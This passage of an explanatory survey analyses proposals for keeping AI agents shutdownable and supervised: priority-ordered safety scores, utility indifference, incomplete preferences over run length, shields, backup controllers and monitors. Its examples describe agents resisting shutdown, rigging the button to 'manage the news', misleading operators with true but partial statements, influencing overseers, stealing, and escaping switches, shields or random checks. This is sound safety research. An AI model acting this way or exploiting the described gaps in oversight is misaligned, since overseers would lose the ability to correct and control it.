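In the favourable case, optimizing the proxy further keeps helping. In worse cases it stops helping and then does harm, and the true value may fall without limit. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because a proxy leaves many things unspecified and its error can grow in any of them. Nobody can check this beforehand, since people cannot write their true goal as a formula and compare it with the proxy. If a system has passed the point where optimization becomes harmful and also resists correction, its developers cannot go back. Maier and colleagues therefore propose that developers stop optimizing early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so that it cannot improve beyond a certain point.

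*Embedded Agency* gives a further reason not to rely on tests of weaker systems. Some failures occur only when a system is powerful enough to work against the measure, so a long record of safe results at low levels of optimization may not reveal them.

One objection is that the mathematics does not show that the harmful case is the usual one. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results hold only for particular families of distributions. The proxy's error can grow in many respects, but this does not show that extreme errors are more common than extreme successes. Maier and colleagues do not measure either for a real system. Their claim that the damage would be irreversible also depends on instrumental convergence, which Thorstad, Gallow and others dispute.

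It is also hard to choose a limit without knowing the breaking point, because a limit beyond that point gives no protection and one far below it gives up benefits unnecessarily. Maier and colleagues do not explain how to set either of the limits they propose. A cap on training or model size might also miss much of the optimization that matters, because a company can generate thousands of solutions with a finished model and keep the one with the highest score.

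Their argument makes a better case for increasing optimization in small steps, with a thorough check after each, than for any particular limit. Small steps are only safe if people can detect and repair the damage from each step before taking the next. Maier and colleagues doubt that people could do this for very capable systems.

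## Placing fixed constraints above the task

A large enough reward can override a penalty for side effects, so some researchers want conditions that no task reward can outweigh. Designers can give these conditions top priority in the agent's objective, build them into how the agent compares futures with and without a shutdown, or enforce them through a separate mechanism that blocks its actions. Designers still have to set the conditions before deployment, so a condition can fail in new circumstances just as an objective can.

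### Deference first, the task last

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the agent's single reward with five scores, in order of priority:

1. *Deference:* +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for a human's approval, −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access:* a loss for any change in the probability, as the agent estimates it, that the off switch works.
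3. *Truthfulness:* +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution:* an impact penalty, adapted to an agent that cannot observe everything.
5. *Task:* the ordinary reward, which must lie between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores. To keep the order of priority, the weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\dots>\alpha_5>0$ must be far enough apart:

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5$$

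The last condition ensures that a side effect with a caution score of $c$ loses the agent more points than the task could ever gain it. For example, if $B$ is 10 and $c$ is −0.1, weights of 700, 500, 450, 400 and 1 are enough (these figures are not from the paper). Acting without approval then loses the agent 1,400 points compared with waiting, while the most it could gain from truthfulness, caution and the task together is 1,320.

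Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids lasting side effects. It does what is best for the task only within these constraints. In the original off-switch game, the robot waited because the human might know something useful, and it stopped waiting once it was confident enough. Nayebi's agent waits regardless of how confident it is or how often the human errs.

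An agent that must wait for a person to approve every step is no longer an autonomous decision system. A company could let one approval cover a whole plan, but then the person approving it would have to foresee the plan's effects.

Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. The guarantee of a benefit assumes a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever its proposed action looks worse than a shutdown. An operator who approves every proposed action does not meet that condition.

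### When the safety scores are learned

In practice, developers would have to train a model to estimate the five scores. Nayebi allows for errors with a second theorem:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$$

Failure means the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a lasting side effect. $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total score in any situation. $C$ depends on the weights and is about 0.065 in the example. If the errors in brackets add up to one point, the chance of failure is at most 6.5%.

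The weak point is the phrase "in any situation". If the learned deference score has the wrong sign in a single rare situation, the error there is 1,400 points, and the bound rises far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which can be tiny even when a score is badly wrong in a few rare cases. But the theorem requires the score to be accurate in every situation, and training cannot ensure that after a distribution shift.

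A third theorem covers many rounds, but it requires every safety margin to be greater than $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. The margin that protects against side effects is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the conditions on the weights make $B_{\max}$ greater than $4.5\,\alpha_4$. The requirement can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 0.1. An agent with such a low discount factor values a reward one round from now at less than a tenth of the same reward today, so it could not plan a day's maintenance. Widening the gaps between the weights, as Nayebi suggests for agents that look further ahead, would not help because larger weights raise both sides of the condition.

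The theorems also assume that it is already clear what counts as a command and as a working switch. In the game, waiting and switching off are moves with a fixed meaning. For language models, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability that the model assigns to a token that makes it stop. This measures how ready the model is to stop, but not whether the right person asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed even planted requests in the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, might score well on this measure. The switch score depends on the agent's beliefs about its situation, so it stays perfect if the agent has started a program on a server that the switch does not reach and its beliefs leave this out.

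In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued against adding penalties for deception to an agent's objective, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers has a reason to look for methods that the definition of deception does not cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Ranking the penalty above the task ensures that no reward can outweigh it, but does not close gaps in the definition. Nayebi's truthfulness score, for instance, is based on whether each statement is true, so a grid agent could get the full score by truthfully telling its operator that a plan will cut outages by half, without mentioning that it does so by loosening the safety thresholds.

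### Making the agent indifferent to shutdown

Another approach is to remove the agent's reason to interfere with the switch. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore asked what would happen if the AI did not care whether the explosion took place.

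Soares and colleagues worked this out for a shutdown button. The agent first takes an action $a$, then learns whether someone has pressed the button, then acts again. Its utility is

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody does}\end{cases}$$

where $U_N$ scores normal work, $U_S$ scores a safe shutdown, and the correction is

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

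Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. The correction adds 6 to the value of shutting down, so the agent expects 10 either way and gains nothing by making a press of the shutdown button more or less likely. After a press, the correction is the same whatever the agent does next, so the agent still does best by shutting down properly.

Soares and colleagues found that this agent also has no reason to keep the button working. In their example, the agent writes the software for a fleet of construction machines, and making the machines obey the button would take a little extra effort. The agent will not make that effort, no matter how low $U_S$ rates a shutdown that leaves the machines running, because the correction offsets the low rating.

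The agent may also try to "manage the news". Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The correction gives the agent as much after a press as it expects without one, so it now expects 10 in both cases. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A more capable agent might precommit to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people would press the button.

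Even with both problems solved, someone would still have to define what counts as shutting down. An agent partway through a construction project could endanger people nearby if it stopped controlling its equipment immediately, but it could stay active for days if it had to dismantle everything first. An agent rerouting power on a grid would raise the same problem, and a definition written for normal conditions might be wrong during a storm.

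### No preference between short and long runs

An agent that is indifferent between two futures will prefer one of them as soon as that one becomes slightly better. Thornley's theorem on shutdown assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that cannot compare some outcomes. Such an agent has preferences between runs with the same number of steps before shutdown, but none between runs of different lengths.

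Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. For example, a person might always choose mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint, but choose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. These preferences are *incomplete* because adding chips improves the mint but does not make the person always choose it over pistachio. Thornley's agent would choose at random between a short run and a long one, however much either was improved.

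Real choices are uncertain, because almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent compares two options with the same possible lengths by adding up their values for each length. It ignores how likely each length is. It chooses $X$ over $Y$ if

$$\sum_{l}u(X\mid l)>\sum_{l}u(Y\mid l),$$

where $u(X\mid l)$ is the expected value of $X$ if the run has length $l$.

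In a simplified version of one of Thornley's examples, a grid agent can do work worth 1 in this step and, if it is still running, work worth 2 in the next. Resisting shutdown would use up this step but raise the chance of reaching the next one from 10% to 90%.

| | Value of a one-step run | Value of a two-step run | Expected value | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
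| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |

An ordinary maximizer resists because 1.8 is more than 1.2, but Thornley's agent does not, because resisting leaves it worse off at either length. The argument requires resistance to have some downside for the agent. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because resisting takes resources that the agent could have used for its goals.

The agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn either 1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and 3 later. It adds each option's total with an early shutdown to its total without one, gets 2 and 3, and chooses to wait. It also has some incentive to manage the news. Thornley answers that building a device for this purpose takes resources, often enough to make it unattractive. An agent that did build one would choose the method that used the fewest resources. Since it would not use extra resources to hide the device and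 avoid an early shutdown, people would probably notice.

### Training results

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave this way. An agent collects coins in a small grid world before a time limit, and it can press a button that delays the shutdown. It plays the same world 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier choices. The reward for a coin of value $c$ in round $i$ is

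$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $a$ is how many times the agent has chosen the current run length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect at that length, and $\lambda$ is a number below 1. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run in all of the first four rounds. In the fifth round, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.81 and a short one by 1.23. The agent cannot remember which length it has been choosing, so its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

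Cullen and colleagues tested reinforcement learning agents on grid worlds they had not seen in training. *Neutrality* measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the lengths, and its maximum is 1 when there are two lengths. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Agents with the new reward scored about 0.75 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness. Ordinary agents scored 0 on neutrality and 0.64 to 0.67 on usefulness. The researchers think the randomness kept the new agents from fitting their training worlds too closely.

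They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such worlds. In 1,000 test cases, it took the best short route 564 times and the best long route 436 times, and never a worse one. The coins in the test had higher values than in training, which is a mild distribution shift.

The evidence on shutdown itself is much weaker. In 100 further cases, the language model could choose to influence a human overseer, which brought a higher expected reward but reduced oversight. The ordinary model did so 91% of the time and the new one 47%. That is a large drop, but choosing at random between the two options would give about 50%. An agent that followed Thornley's rule would never have influenced the overseer, because the other option had a higher value for each run length. The new model may have learned to choose at random in problems that look like its training problems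 without learning to ignore its chances of survival. Cullen and colleagues leave a direct test of this possibility to later work.

### What the design costs in performance

Thorstad argues that agents trained this way give up too much. He compares them to a person who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off having kept the money. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Likewise, Cullen and colleagues' agent does as well as it can at each run length but does not try to get a longer run, even when a longer run is far better. Their measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares the agent only with others that have the same run length.

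If the short route yields a coin worth 2 and the long route yields a coin worth 4, a neutral agent collects 3 on average and an ordinary agent collects 4. If the long route's coin is worth 100, the neutral agent averages 51 and the ordinary agent 100. With two possible lengths, the neutral agent collects at most about half less than the ordinary agent, but with ten equally likely lengths it could collect up to 90% less.

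Thornley's account of uncertain choices, which predates Thorstad's paper, contains a partial reply. The agent chooses at random between options whose sets of possible run lengths differ. Thornley expects such choices in training but not in use, where a shutdown could come at almost any time. In use, the agent follows the summing rule, which lets it plan ahead. It is also reasonable for a company to decide how long its agent should run, and an agent that does not try to run longer leaves that decision to the company.

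But the summing rule has its own drawback, which Thornley illustrates with an agent that cares about its user's bank balance. The agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it works honestly, it has a 99% chance of staying on and earning another $100. If it steals, the chance is 1%. Honest work brings $100 on average and theft brings $3, but the agent steals because theft pays a dollar more whether or not it gets shut down. The agent makes the same mistake as the tax dodger, so the threat of shutdown does not deter it from anything.

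Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down. They can then retrain it to dislike theft, and repeat this for each new fault. That is a good answer when somebody notices the fault and can undo the damage, but it does not help with a catastrophic blackout. Thorstad argues more broadly that accepting this drawback makes sense only if agents would otherwise resist shutdown in dangerous situations, which he thinks nobody has shown.

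Thornley expects this constraint to hold up better in new conditions than full alignment would, because it is simple and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasted. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. Thornley suggests defining "shutdown" as the receipt of a specific signal. Being run over by a car is then not a shutdown, so the agent can still take care to avoid it. But if engineers lose the signal channel in an emergency and cut the power instead, that is not a shutdown either, and the agent may use resources to avoid it.

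### A shield for the power grid

Designers can also leave the agent's goal alone and check its actions from outside. A *shield* is a program that sits between the agent and the equipment and lets through only actions that leave the system able to stay safe. Engineers derive it from a model of how the system can behave and a rule written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for describing what happens over time.

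Suppose two power lines supply a district and each can carry 100 megawatts. The agent sometimes disconnects one for repair. A shield for this case could work as follows:

1. The engineers write the rule $\Box\,(\text{load}\le\text{capacity})$. The box means "at every step from now on".
2. They describe what the grid can do. The load rises by at most 10 megawatts per step and never exceeds 180. A disconnected line comes back three steps after someone orders its return.
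3. A program works backwards from the states that break the rule. It marks a state as unsafe if every available action could lead to a violation. With one line out, a load of 80 is just safe. If the shield orders the line back now, the load can reach 90 and then 100 before the line returns. A load of 85 could reach 105 in that time, so it is unsafe.
4. The program turns this into a list of permitted actions. The agent may disconnect a line, or leave it disconnected, only while the load is at most 70, because the load could be 80 by the next step.
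5. In operation, the agent proposes a disconnection at a load of 75. One line could easily carry that, and a check of the present state alone would allow it. The shield blocks it and keeps both lines connected.
6. Later the load falls to 65 and the shield permits the disconnection. When the load climbs to 75, the shield orders the line back, whether or not the agent has finished the repair.

Unlike worst-case training, which tries to improve the agent's policy, a shield works even if the policy is bad. Its guarantee holds whatever goal the agent has learned, as long as the agent cannot rewrite the shield. A coding agent with access to all of the company's software could rewrite it, so the shield would have to run on a machine that the agent cannot change.

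The shield also depends on the engineers' model of how fast the load can rise. If a heat wave makes the load rise by 20 megawatts per step, faster than the model assumes, the shield still permits a disconnection at 65 megawatts. The load then reaches 85 megawatts in the next step and 105 in the one after, before the line can return to service. Engineers can allow for faster increases in the model, but the shield will then permit fewer repairs.

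Load and capacity are also unusually easy to measure. A shield against "harm" or "deception" would need a program to detect them, and that program would probably be another learned model with its own blind spots.

### A verified backup controller

Engineers may be unable to compute a complete list of safe actions for a large system. They can instead pair the agent with a much simpler backup controller whose behaviour they can verify. They prove that the backup can bring the system to safety from any state within a certain boundary. The agent runs everything until the state comes close to the boundary, when a switch hands control to the backup. On the grid, the backup might reconnect every available line and cut off customers in a fixed order until the load is low enough.

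People then have to verify only the backup, the boundary and the switch, not the neural network. The boundary must leave enough time for sensors to detect the problem and for the backup to take over. If the boundary is set cautiously, the backup takes over often and interrupts the agent's work, which gives people a reason to move the boundary or disable the switch.

An Uber self-driving car killed a woman in March 2018. Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, recount that the car detected her six seconds before the crash and classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It recognized the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before the impact, but Uber had disabled emergency braking in these circumstances to reduce erratic driving. The system was also not designed to alert the human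 driver. A verified brake would not have helped while it was disabled, and if enabled, it would still have depended on a vision system that recognized the danger late.

### Monitors that hand the decision to a person

A monitor checks for signs that the agent has left the conditions it can handle. *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* (Paudel, 2022) surveys such monitors in robotics. In one method, from Gurău and colleagues (2018), a robot records how well it detected pedestrians at each place. When it returns to a place, it uses the record to decide whether to drive itself or let a person take over, weighing the harm from a mistake against the burden of intervention. In another method, a separate model uses the camera image to predict whether the robot's perception is about to fail.

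Abraham and colleagues designed a monitor for rescue drones, though they had not yet fully implemented it. In their example, a drone searching in snow detects a possible victim with a confidence of 0.43 and asks the operator before switching from searching to tracking the person. A vision model can assign high confidence to a wrong detection in conditions unlike its training data, so the design also compares the weather, light and terrain with those in the training images. This comparison covers only the factors the designers listed, so it would catch snow if they had included weather but miss a change in anything they had left out.

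The operator's attention is limited too. If several drones request help at once, the design ranks the requests, and those still waiting act autonomously until the operator is free. A disaster that puts many drones in unfamiliar conditions at once would therefore leave some of them unsupervised when they most need supervision.

### Asking a mentor in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help can correct a wrongly learned goal. They used the game CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end learn to run right and ignore the coin. They trained one agent this way and used a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, as its mentor. When the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next move. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels with the coin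 in a random place.

In the first set of tests, the agent requested help when it was uncertain which move to make. Five ways of measuring this uncertainty worked about equally well, and all did better than playing without help. But the agent mostly requested help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It was competently pursuing the wrong goal, so seeing a coin in the middle of the level did not make it more uncertain about its next move.

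The researchers then used an anomaly detector, a program trained to flag anything unlike the training levels. It did better with the agent's internal representation of the scene than with the raw image. But asking at random moments, regardless of the scene, worked about as well as the detectors and clearly better than the uncertainty measures.

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask the mentor for help. Most real deployments couldn't do this, because it requires knowing the new conditions in advance. Both programs did better than all the other methods and the mentor playing alone. The program that saw the image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other saw only the agent's internal representation, and asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin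 present and 13.4% without it. It seemed to respond to ledges, where a coin often lay.

This suggests that the agent's internal representation did not contain the coin. In training, the agent could earn its reward without detecting the coin, so it never learned to. A monitor that relies on what an agent has learned to represent may therefore miss the feature that separates the learned goal from the intended one. A monitor that works from the raw input avoids this problem, but it has to distinguish important changes in a few pixels from many unimportant ones.

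Random checks do not rely on a definition of "unfamiliar", which a distribution shift could make wrong. They suit a game in which early guidance can set the agent on the right path. They are much less useful against a single disastrous action. A company that checked a random 5% of its grid agent's actions would have a 95% chance of missing that action.
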